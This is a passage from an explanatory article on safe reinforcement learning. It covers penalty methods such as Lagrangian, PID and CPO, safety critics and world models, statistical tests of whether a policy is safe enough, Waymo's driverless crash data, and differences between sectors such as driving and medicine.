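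The number of episodes an agent needs to become safe also depends on how much data it collects per update. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, before each update for their simpler robots. An agent that needs 20 updates to get within its budget will have run 600 episodes by then.

### Damping the swings

The multiplier in the table is a running total of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two faster terms. With $\Delta$ for the current excess over the budget, the penalty becomes

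$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_I \textstyle\sum \Delta + K_P\,\Delta + K_D \max(0,\, J_c^{\text{now}} - J_c^{\text{before}})\big),$$

where the sum, too, is kept from falling below zero.

The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, adds a penalty proportional to the current excess, which disappears as soon as the excess does. With $K_I = 1$, $K_P = 0.5$ and $K_D = 0$, the robot's cost goes from 6 to 5, 3.5, 3.25, 3.9 and 4.3 over five updates, and the swings keep shrinking. The derivative term adds a penalty when the cost is rising, even if the agent is still within budget. At the start of the sixth update in the table, the cost has just risen from 2 to 4 and the multiplier is 0. With $K_D = 1$, the derivative term would add a penalty of 2 and hold the cost at 4 for that update.

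Achiam (2021) tested PID control on Safety Gym in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The proportional term reduced swings in cost and return in a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, and the derivative term could prevent overshoot. With integral control alone, a high learning rate made the penalty swing sharply and lowered the return. PID control can shorten the unsafe period by preventing later violations, but it adjusts the penalty only after measuring costs, so an agent that starts over budget still does some harm first. The ADRC Lagrangian method of 2026 continues this work with a different controller.

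Another way to avoid the lag is to fix the price and charge it only on the excess. Zhang and colleagues call their version Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO). In the example from Ramirez and colleagues, where the danger $\sin x$ must not exceed 0.5, no fixed penalty on the danger itself singled out the best permitted speed. A penalty on the excess does. The agent minimises

$$\cos x + \kappa \max(0,\, \sin x - 0.5),$$

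and for every $\kappa$ above about 1.73 the minimum is at $x = \pi/6$, the speed they wanted.

The designer still has to choose $\kappa$, but Zhang and colleagues, who used $\kappa = 5$, found that learning curves were almost identical once $\kappa$ was large enough. Removing the multiplier doesn't guarantee safe training, however. P3O uses the same kind of penalty, and it had the most cumulative violation on nearly every task in the 2026 benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues.

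### CPO: a limit on every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and three colleagues published in 2017, checks the predicted cost of each update before making it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark of eight methods, give its conditions for replacing the current policy $\pi_k$ with a new policy $\pi$:

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

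The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is how much more future cost results from taking action $a$ in state $s$ than from following the current policy there. The first condition adds the predicted change in cost to the current policy's cost and requires the total to stay within the budget. The second keeps the new policy close to the current one, because the prediction uses data from the current policy and becomes unreliable as the two policies grow further apart.

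If the budget is 25 and the current policy costs 20, CPO may choose an update with a predicted cost increase of up to 5. But it has to estimate both the current cost and the increase. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, so the true cost could easily be 25 already. CPO also approximates the objective and constraints to make each update quick to compute. The errors probably don't cancel out, because choosing the most rewarding permitted update tends to favor updates whose cost has been underestimated.

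Ray and colleagues tested CPO on all 18 Safety Gym tasks that have a safety limit, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, three times per task. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore the limit, and the Lagrangian versions add a multiplier. The results are percentages of the figures for PPO:

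| Method | Final return | Final cost above budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0 | 2.6 | 24.5 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but exceeded the limit on almost every task. With the four-legged robot, it even ended slightly further over the limit than PPO. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and note that the result contradicts the 2017 paper. Achiam worked on both papers, so he had no obvious interest in making CPO look bad.

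The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but their multiplier carries over from one update to the next. If an update was supposed to lower the cost by 10 and did not lower it at all, the excess remains at the next measurement and raises the multiplier further. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so it can repeat the same error indefinitely. This difference is a likely explanation for the gap, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

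These are old results with hand-tuned settings, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with their own implementation. They set the target cost to zero and trained a simulated four-legged robot for 30 million steps to reach goals among eight hazards. CPO finished with a return of 60.2 and a cost of 8.1 per episode, almost the same as unconstrained TRPO at 59.4 and 8.0. TRPO-Lagrangian finished with 35.0 and 2.8. With a simple point robot, CPO finished with 25.9 and 3.2, close to TRPO-Lagrangian's 25.5 and 2.5, so CPO is weak mainly when the robot is hard to control.

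### Reusing old experience

The methods in the Safety Gym table are on-policy, meaning they learn from the latest batch of experience and then discard it. An off-policy method keeps its experience in a replay buffer and can learn from the same collision many times. Ray and colleagues recommended further work on methods that store experience this way.

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, a follow-up to the driving study, gives an idea of how many unsafe steps an off-policy method can avoid. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained an off-policy Lagrangian method on a Safety Gym task for 500,000 steps, a twentieth of the 10 million in the 2019 tests. At the end of training, it was unsafe in 2.47 per cent of steps, just within the 2.5 per cent that the 2019 budget allowed. Over the whole of training, it was unsafe in 4.31 per cent, or about 21,600 steps. An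 on-policy agent that averaged exactly 2.5 per cent over 10 million steps would have had 250,000 unsafe steps.

The comparison is rough because the two tests used different layouts and target costs, but it suggests that a replay buffer can greatly shorten the unsafe period. The off-policy agent had the higher cost rate but did less than a tenth of the other agent's total harm, so comparing cost rates alone would have been misleading. The agent makes fewer dangerous attempts because it learns more from each one, not because the replay buffer makes any single step safer.

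### Predicting cost before acting

A safety critic is a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow if the agent takes a given action and then continues with its usual policy. This lets the agent learn from danger that is still some way off. Zhang and colleagues discount future cost by 0.99 per step and mostly limit the prediction to 0.1. An accident that is certain to happen 229 steps ahead (about 23 seconds for the warehouse robot) adds 0.1 to the prediction, so with a perfectly accurate critic, the limit would rule out any action certain to lead to an accident sooner than that.

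Algorithms use these predictions in different ways. Recovery RL switches to a second policy, trained only to reduce risk, whenever the predicted cost is too high. The Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which Zhang and colleagues propose in the follow-up study, trains the policy with a penalty on excess predicted cost. It also corrects each action before the agent takes it, in up to 20 small steps that lower the predicted cost.

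When a four-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit, adding the correction to the penalty reduced the share of training steps over the limit from 2.53 to 0.63 per cent. When a simulated drone had to stay inside a permitted area, the share of steps outside it fell from 8.74 to 5.35 per cent. The correction without the penalty did much worse, with violations in 13.25 per cent of steps on the robot task and 18.24 per cent on the drone task. A good safety critic can therefore lower the harm per step as well as shorten the unsafe period. The correction makes each decision about five times slower, but 400 decisions a second is still plenty for a robot that needs ten.

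However, the critic first has to learn what is dangerous, often from the agent's own accidents. In the driving study, Recovery RL spent the first fifth of the run (200,000 steps on the main task) training its critic without using it. Zhao and colleagues gave two methods an even longer warm-up, running unconstrained TRPO for the first third of training.

The effect appears in a task where a three-jointed arm has to reach goals among hazards. One of the two methods, TRPO with a Safety Layer, corrects actions using a linear prediction of the next step's cost. It finished with the lowest cost of all eight methods, 0.48 per episode compared with 2.14 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But over 6 million training steps it accumulated about 69,000 units of cost, twice as much as TRPO-Lagrangian. If cost accumulated during the warm-up at unconstrained TRPO's average rate, the warm-up accounts for about 59,000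 of those units. The figures come from only two runs per method, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A poor cost prediction can also make an agent less safe than having no prediction. On the four-legged robot, the Safety Layer finished with a cost of 46 per episode, almost six times that of TRPO without any safety method. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear prediction, which does not fit the robot's complicated movement.

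### Practising in a learned model

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next state, the reward and the cost of an action. The agent can practise inside it without causing real collisions. SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues published in 2023, combines such a model with a Lagrangian method. It reports nearly zero cost on several tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, including some where the agent sees only camera images. ActSafe and SOOPER also train in a learned model, but they use pessimistic estimates where the model's predictions are uncertain.

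Practice in the model can replace many of the real episodes the agent would otherwise need, including those spent slowly raising the multiplier, which shortens the unsafe period on the real system. But unless someone supplies accident data, the model has to learn about accidents from ones the agent actually has. If one step in 10,000 leads to a collision, 50,000 steps of data contain only about five collisions. The model may then predict ordinary driving very well and collisions badly, in which case further practice raises the return but leaves the harm about the same. Even if the trained agent causes almost no harm, that doesn't show how much harm occurred while training the model.

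### Starting from recordings or a simulator

Recorded data and simulators can improve the agent's starting policy, which can lower the harm per step from the first episode and shorten the unsafe period. One version of SOOPER's race car started from recorded data. Zhang and colleagues say that an advantage of off-policy methods for driving is that they can learn from past logs and human demonstrations, but their own experiments start without them.

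Recordings of careful drivers contain few accidents, so a safety critic trained only on safe trips may predict zero cost everywhere. A simulator can supply the missing accidents. Recordings also don't cover every state that a new policy may reach. The original Safety Layer learned its cost prediction from recorded data, but Zhang and colleagues were concerned about this mismatch and trained the cost prediction alongside the policy.

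The multiplier needs a good starting value too. Suppose engineers train the robot from the earlier table in a simulator until its cost is 4 and its multiplier is 2. If they transfer both the policy and the multiplier to the warehouse, and the simulator was accurate, the cost stays at 4. If they transfer the policy but reset the multiplier to 0, the first update makes the robot unsafe by raising its cost to 6, and the swings start again.

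### The driving results

The main task in the 2022 driving study was to steer a simulated car to its destination through traffic twice as dense as in the original version. A step counted as unsafe if the car hit something or left the road. Each method had five training runs of 1 million steps. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) is a Lagrangian method in which a neural network sets a different multiplier for each state.

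| Method | Trips completed | Final cost per episode | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.2 | 5% |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 9.2 | 2% |
| Safety Layer | 73% | 12.9 | 4% |
| EPO | 73% | 4.3 | 1% |
| FAC | 68% | 3.3 | 1% |

Recovery RL completed the most trips but also had the most unsafe steps in training, about 50,000 against 10,000 for FAC. The differences in safety are better established than the differences in performance. The completion rates have margins of error of 4 to 6 percentage points, so Recovery RL may not complete more trips than the Lagrangian method, but its final cost is clearly several times that of FAC. No method came close to the zero cost that Zhang and colleagues were aiming for. They proposed EPO, so its good results need independent confirmation.

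Methods that produce similarly safe policies can differ widely in how safe they are during training. In the follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues had agents balance a pole on a cart for 100,000 steps without letting the pole turn too fast. Four methods finished with at most 0.1 per cent of steps unsafe. The Lagrangian method had the highest final return of the four, but 9.1 per cent of its training steps were unsafe, compared with 1.8 per cent for USL. Recovery RL was unsafe in 16.6 per cent of its training steps.

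### Whether faster learning is safer

Replay buffers and world models can reduce the number of trials an agent needs, but two tasks from the follow-up study show that whether this also reduces harm depends on what the agent is learning. In the first, a robot arm must push a cube to a target without hitting another cube. The second is the Safety Gym task. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm that ignores the limit.

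| Method | Arm: final return | Arm: unsafe steps in training | Safety Gym: final return | Safety Gym: unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL | 0.96 | 1.6% | 6.4 | 3.1% |
| FAC | 0.92 | 4.3% | 9.7 | 4.0% |
| Recovery RL | 0.89 | 6.2% | 12.2 | 6.4% |
| Lagrangian | 0.77 | 10.4% | 12.3 | 4.3% |
| Safety Layer | 0.55 | 12.9% | 13.6 | 5.8% |
| TD3 | 0.16 | 12.4% | 13.7 | 12.8% |

On the arm task, the methods with the highest returns were also the safest in training, probably because collisions get in the way of pushing the cube, so learning the task largely means learning to avoid collisions. On the Safety Gym task, the order was almost reversed, presumably because the shortest way to the goal leads through the hazards. USL was the safest there, but its return was less than half of TD3's.

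When unsafe behaviour earns more reward, an efficient learner can become unsafe sooner. The robot with the speed limit can't break the limit until it has learned to run, so a low violation rate in the first few thousand steps doesn't show that it has learned to be safe. With TD3, it exceeded the limit in 63 per cent of steps across training and 95 per cent by the end. The Lagrangian method also got worse, from an average of 8 per cent over training to 27 per cent at the end.

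Faster policy updates don't necessarily help either if the penalty still adjusts slowly. Suppose the robot in the multiplier example responds twice as strongly to both reward and penalty, with the same $\eta$. Its cost then cycles through 6, 6, 2, 2, so it is over budget in two updates out of four, compared with two out of six for the slower robot. The average excess per update rises from 0.67 to 1. To benefit from learning faster, this robot would also need a penalty that adjusts faster, for example through the proportional term.

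## How much evidence shows that an agent is safe enough

Learner A gets within its budget after episode 200, but people watching the warehouse floor could not know that at episode 201, because they see only single episodes. They need further trials to tell a safe policy from a lucky one, and the rarer the harm, the more trials they need.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company accepts at most one injury in 10,000 deliveries. It switches off the robot's learning, so that the policy stays fixed, and counts injuries. If each delivery independently causes an injury with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ deliveries without one is $(1-p)^n$. The company can rule out any $p$ that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies

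$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

The 95 per cent means that a robot at or above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. A robot that passes isn't necessarily 95 per cent likely to be safe. If only 10 of 1,000 designs were below the limit and the rest were just over it, about 50 of the unsafe designs would pass, along with at most 10 safe ones.

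A robot has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its injury rate is half the permitted rate, it completes 30,000 deliveries without an injury 22 per cent of the time. If its rate is a tenth of the permitted rate, it does so 74 per cent of the time. To allow for one injury during the test, a company has to plan about 47,000 deliveries, and to allow for two, about 63,000. The trials also have to resemble later use, since 30,000 deliveries on a dry floor are poor evidence that the robot is safe on a wet one.

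### When testing takes longer than learning

At 50 deliveries a day, A is over its budget for 4 days and B for 40. Suppose both also meet the injury limit from then on. Testing this with one robot takes 600 days, so the company would know that A is safe enough on day 604 and B on day 640. For rare harms, the speed of learning has little effect on when the company knows the robot is safe enough, but it still affects how much harm the robot does before the test begins.

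A hundred robots with the same fixed policy could finish the test in six days, but they would be making real deliveries among people. If the policy were ten times over the limit, the fleet would injure about five people a day until someone stopped it.

Evidence about frequent harms comes much faster. A settles at an average of 0.5 near-miss steps per episode, against a budget of 1. If the number of near-miss steps per episode has a standard deviation of 5, the company needs about 620 episodes for an 80 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the average is within budget.

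### Evidence about an agent that keeps learning

An agent that keeps learning gets a new, untested policy with every update. Suppose the robot completes 30,000 deliveries without an injury but updates its policy every 1,000. The newest policy has made at most 1,000 clean deliveries, which show only that its injury rate is below about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the target. But the full run shows that the average rate across the thirty policies was below 1 in 10,000.

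If no update made the robot more dangerous, the earlier deliveries count fully as evidence for the newest policy, because it is at least as safe as the average policy that made them. This assumption is strong for a neural network that can forget what it learned, or for a method whose penalty swings. Engineers can also keep one part of the robot fixed, such as an automatic brake, and collect evidence about that part across updates, but the old trials test the brake only in situations that arose under the old policies.

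### Deploying an update only if it passes a test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, require a new policy to pass a statistical test before deployment. The user chooses a minimum expected return $\rho_-$ and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to pick one candidate policy and the other four fifths to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in place.

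The split matters because testing several candidates on the same data gives each a chance to pass by luck. With two candidates, the probability of wrongly approving at least one can be as high as $2\delta$.

The candidate doesn't have to run during the test. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), the same three researchers had shown how to bound a policy's return using episodes from other policies. The method, importance sampling, multiplies the return of each recorded episode by

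$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is how much more likely the new policy was to choose those actions. If it is 5 per cent more likely to choose each of 100 actions, the episode counts about 130 times. A handful of episodes can then dominate the estimate, and the bound becomes very loose.

Thomas and colleagues note that if the old policy never tried some action that the new one takes, the estimated return is too low. Underestimating return is cautious, but underestimating cost makes the new policy look safer than it is. If the recordings contain no injuries, the estimated injury rate is zero for every new policy, however dangerous.

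In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, 900 episodes were enough to find a safe improvement using the bound with the fewest assumptions, or 400 with extra protection against overfitting. An approximate bound based on resampling the data sometimes needed only 50. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, fewer than 0.6 per cent of approvals were wrong in Mountain Car, and none were in the other two tasks. The proof doesn't fully cover the version used in these experiments, which reuses test data for later candidates.

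*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) later compared its own method with this approach, but used confidence levels of 10 per cent and zero. Presumably few changes would have passed a 95 per cent test with the data available.

The error probability also adds up over updates. The 2015 paper bounded it at $2\delta$ for any number of updates, but Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$ for $k$ updates in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total at 5 per cent over 100 updates, each update has to pass at $\delta = 0.0005$. For the injury limit, this requires about 76,000 clean deliveries per update instead of 30,000.

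"Safe" here means that the expected return doesn't fall below a chosen level, so the test may miss rare harm. If an injury subtracts 100 from the return and happens once in 10,000 deliveries, doubling the injury rate lowers the average return by 0.01. A robot with twice the injury rate could still pass if it were slightly faster. A company worried about injuries would need a separate upper bound on their rate, which again requires the 30,000 trials.

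*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to a driving agent, replacing the current policy only when the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The standard therefore rises with every update, while Thomas and colleagues kept it at the level of the initial policy. But the comparison ignores the error in the current policy's estimate, so if that estimate is too low by chance, a worse candidate can pass.

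### Checking the results as they come in

A company will probably look at its injury figures every day, and this can invalidate a test designed for a fixed number of trials. Suppose it starts a new count after each injury and declares the robot safe at the first run of 30,000 clean deliveries. A robot whose injury rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, so it will eventually pass, after 20 attempts on average.

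Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for repeated checking. One version keeps a score that starts at 1 and compares the limit of one injury in 10,000 with a much lower rate, say one in 100,000. Each delivery multiplies the score by the ratio of its probabilities under the two rates:

$$\text{no injury: } \frac{0.99999}{0.9999} \approx 1.00009, \qquad \text{injury: } \frac{0.00001}{0.0001} = 0.1.$$

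If the robot is at or above the limit, the expected score never rises above 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check the score after every delivery and approve the robot as soon as the score reaches 20.

Without injuries, this takes about 33,300 deliveries, 11 per cent more than the fixed test. Each injury adds about 25,600 deliveries, but the company doesn't have to start again. If the company expects a few injuries, it can use one in 20,000 as the lower rate. A test without injuries then takes about 60,000 deliveries, and each injury adds only 14,000.

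Changing policies are still a problem in sequential tests. If the robot learns during the test, a score of 20 is evidence that at least one of its policies was below the limit, but not necessarily the latest one. To approve each new policy, the company has to reset the score and divide the 5 per cent among the policies, for example by giving 2.5 per cent to the first, 1.25 per cent to the second, and half as much each time after that. With a lower rate of one in 100,000, the tenth policy would then need about 110,000 clean deliveries.

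### How far a car has to drive

Road deaths are rare enough to make these numbers enormous. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate, they would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

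without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same cars. Injuries are easier because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million clean miles would be enough.

These distances also depend on the chosen confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million. At 99 per cent, the distance would be about 420 million miles.

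In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the report overlooks similar work in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier. In the same discussion, Phil Koopman calls the report dated because people have since explored many reasons why such a calculation may not show that a vehicle is acceptably safe.

### What driverless crash data show

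In 2016, driving 275 million miles was far from feasible. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million three months earlier. At that rate, its fleet could cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash during those miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. If this was the only death, the upper bound for the fleet is $4.74/271.3$ million, or about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. The data therefore can't yet rule out a death rate as high as the human one, though a single death is no reason to think the rate is that high.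 Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a conclusion about deaths and doesn't report them separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With 3 crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the benchmark.

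Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that human drivers don't report. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

These are the company's own comparisons, though researchers can repeat them with public crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made a separate comparison, counting only crashes serious enough for a police report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports its main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*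 reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo had provided its mileage, so the result doesn't apply to driverless cars in general.

The totals also mix many versions of the software. Waymo says this is common practice in vehicle safety research and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. The combined figures are good evidence about the fleet's average record, but a new release could be worse. In early 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. If one release ran on the whole fleet, about three and a half weeks without a serious crash would show that it beat the human benchmark for serious injuries. To show the same for deaths, it would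 have to run unchanged for well over a year.

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without much snow, so it provides little evidence about motorways or winter driving. The figures also measure the software and human staff together, because the cars can request advice from staff in difficult situations.

### Near misses and simulated crashes

When the harm itself is too rare to count, people can count something more frequent that should predict it. For the warehouse robot, the injury rate is

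$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{near miss}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{near miss}),$$

if every injury begins as a near miss and there is at most one per delivery. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 injures someone. The limit of one injury in 10,000 deliveries then allows one near miss in ten deliveries, and 30 clean deliveries are enough to show that the robot meets it.

This saving holds only if 1 in 1,000 near misses still causes an injury under the new policy. An agent that loses reward for passing within half a metre of people may learn to pass at 51 centimetres, at full speed. Its near misses would then be rarer but more dangerous. If one in 50 injures someone, a robot that just meets the near-miss limit injures someone once every 500 deliveries on average.

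Waymo's figures show that such ratios differ between drivers. On the human benchmark, about 6 per cent of injury crashes are serious, which would predict about ten serious crashes among Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, but there were about three. The human ratio would have overstated the danger of Waymo's crashes, and it could understate the danger for another system.

Simulation can supply rare events. If a person steps out from behind a shelf once in 10,000 deliveries, a real test of 30,000 deliveries contains about three such events, while a simulator can produce 30,000 of them overnight. To estimate the overall failure rate, the company then multiplies the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs in real deliveries, and adds up the results. For this to work, the simulated people have to move like real ones, and the list of situations has to include every important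 one.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But all these crashes happened to human drivers, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

### What counts as acceptable

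All of these tests need a limit, and data alone can't determine it. Waymo compares its cars with the average for all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. In other work, it uses a stricter standard, a sober driver who is watching the road, but there is no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. An insurance study covering 25 million miles found that injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent lower than for all cars and 90 per cent lower than for newer cars, which have better safety equipment, so the stricter comparison made little difference in that study.

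A regulator can instead set a fixed limit. For critical aircraft systems, civil aviation sets it at about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through flying alone that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or over 300 years with 1,000 aircraft always in the air. Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis of the design and tests of its parts.

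The company can also compare the agent with what it replaces. If forklift drivers in the same warehouse injure someone once in 50,000 deliveries, a robot that just meets a limit of one in 10,000 would injure people five times as often. Showing that the robot is at least as safe as the drivers would take 150,000 deliveries without an injury. For driverless taxis, the natural comparison is with human taxi drivers, but Waymo says that no public data exist for them across a wide range of crashes.

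Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, using its own acceptance criteria. It later uses its crash statistics to check whether that process worked, but does not treat them as proof that the cars are safe enough.

Waiting for more evidence can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. But the smaller the advantage, the more driving it takes to demonstrate. If driverless cars had a death rate 10 per cent below the 2013 human rate, they would need to drive about 22 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of showing it at 95 per cent confidence. At Waymo's current pace, that would take more than a century.

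## How driving, medicine, industrial control and AI agents differ

Whether to wait for more evidence depends heavily on what the agent controls. A cooling controller that lets a server room get two degrees too warm can correct the mistake ten minutes later, and any harm falls on its owner, whereas a car that hits a pedestrian can't undo the injury. Four factors explain most of the differences between sectors: whether the agent can practise away from the real system, how bad and how reversible one error is, how quickly the system changes, and who bears the harm.

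### Driving

Driving policies can do most of their training in simulators. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in which the same policy drove every car. One computer with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving per hour. The finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. It also beat earlier methods in recorded scenes with human drivers, despite never training on human data.

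On real roads, this training would have required about 990 million miles of driving. At the 2013 American death rate, human drivers would kill about 11 people over that distance, and an untrained network would kill many more. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's pace in early 2026, the driving would have taken nearly five years.

Recorded driving adds real human behaviour. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, first by copying human drivers and then with reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the recorded scenes. Copying alone worked well in easy scenes, but adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the hardest ones by over 38 per cent. But in simple reconstructions, if the learning car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recorded driver behind it does not react.

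In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues also let a full-size car explore on a real road, where it learned to follow a lane along a 250-metre stretch in a handful of episodes. Its reward was the distance it travelled before the safety driver took over. The driver was the fallback, so the possible harm depended on how quickly a person could react. If the driver takes a second and a half to react, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 21 metres in that time, which is acceptable on an empty lane but not beside a cycle path.

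The failures that still appear on the road mostly involve situations that nobody thought to simulate well enough. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December, and the district continued to report violations after an update meant to fix the problem. No one was hurt in the reported cases, but the same flaw affected the whole fleet at once.

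These cars were running a policy that engineers had already approved, not exploring by trying random actions. For a company that trains in simulation and releases fixed versions, the main concern is the injury rate of each release, because the people harmed are passengers and strangers on the street who never agreed to take part.

### Treatment policies learned from records

Medicine has a few good simulators. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Most serious illnesses have no simulator as reliable, and random exploration on patients is unacceptable. Researchers therefore learn treatment policies from hospital records, which contain the results of doctors' past decisions.

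Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) did this for septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection, in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They used the records of 3,608 patients to learn a rule for when to start a second blood-pressure drug, vasopressin, and checked it on several other groups, the largest with 10,217 patients. The rule would have started the drug in 87 per cent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 per cent. When the doctors' decision matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times the odds when it did not, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. If 40 per cent of patients would die without a match, this odds ratio corresponds to about 35 per cent dying with one.

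The learning itself harmed nobody, but it is hard to know whether the rule would have saved those lives. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) discusses two reasons why.

One problem is a shortage of matching patients. A record shows what happens under a new policy only if the doctor made the same decisions, so the more a policy improves on current practice, the fewer records there are to test it on. Suppose doctors agree with a rule 80 per cent of the time at each of 12 decisions. All 12 decisions would then match for only $0.8^{12}$, or about 7 per cent, of patients, which is about 700 of the 10,217.

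The other problem, unmeasured confounding, is worse because more records don't solve it. Doctors may have started vasopressin early on well-staffed wards, and the patients may have survived because of the staffing. Statistical adjustment can remove the effects only of factors the hospital recorded. The importance sampling that Thomas and colleagues used has the same limitation.

A randomised trial would settle the question by assigning the rule to some patients at random. It would need about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40 to 35 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. So a policy learned without exploration still has to be tried on real patients, but the trial can begin with a rule that doctors consider reasonable.

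### Dose-finding trials

Medicine has long had to decide how fast to explore when the experiments are on people. The first trials of a new cancer drug are designed to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They start with a low dose, often a tenth of the dose that severely harms 10 per cent of rodents, and increase it from there. The starting dose corresponds to a safe policy known in advance in reinforcement learning.

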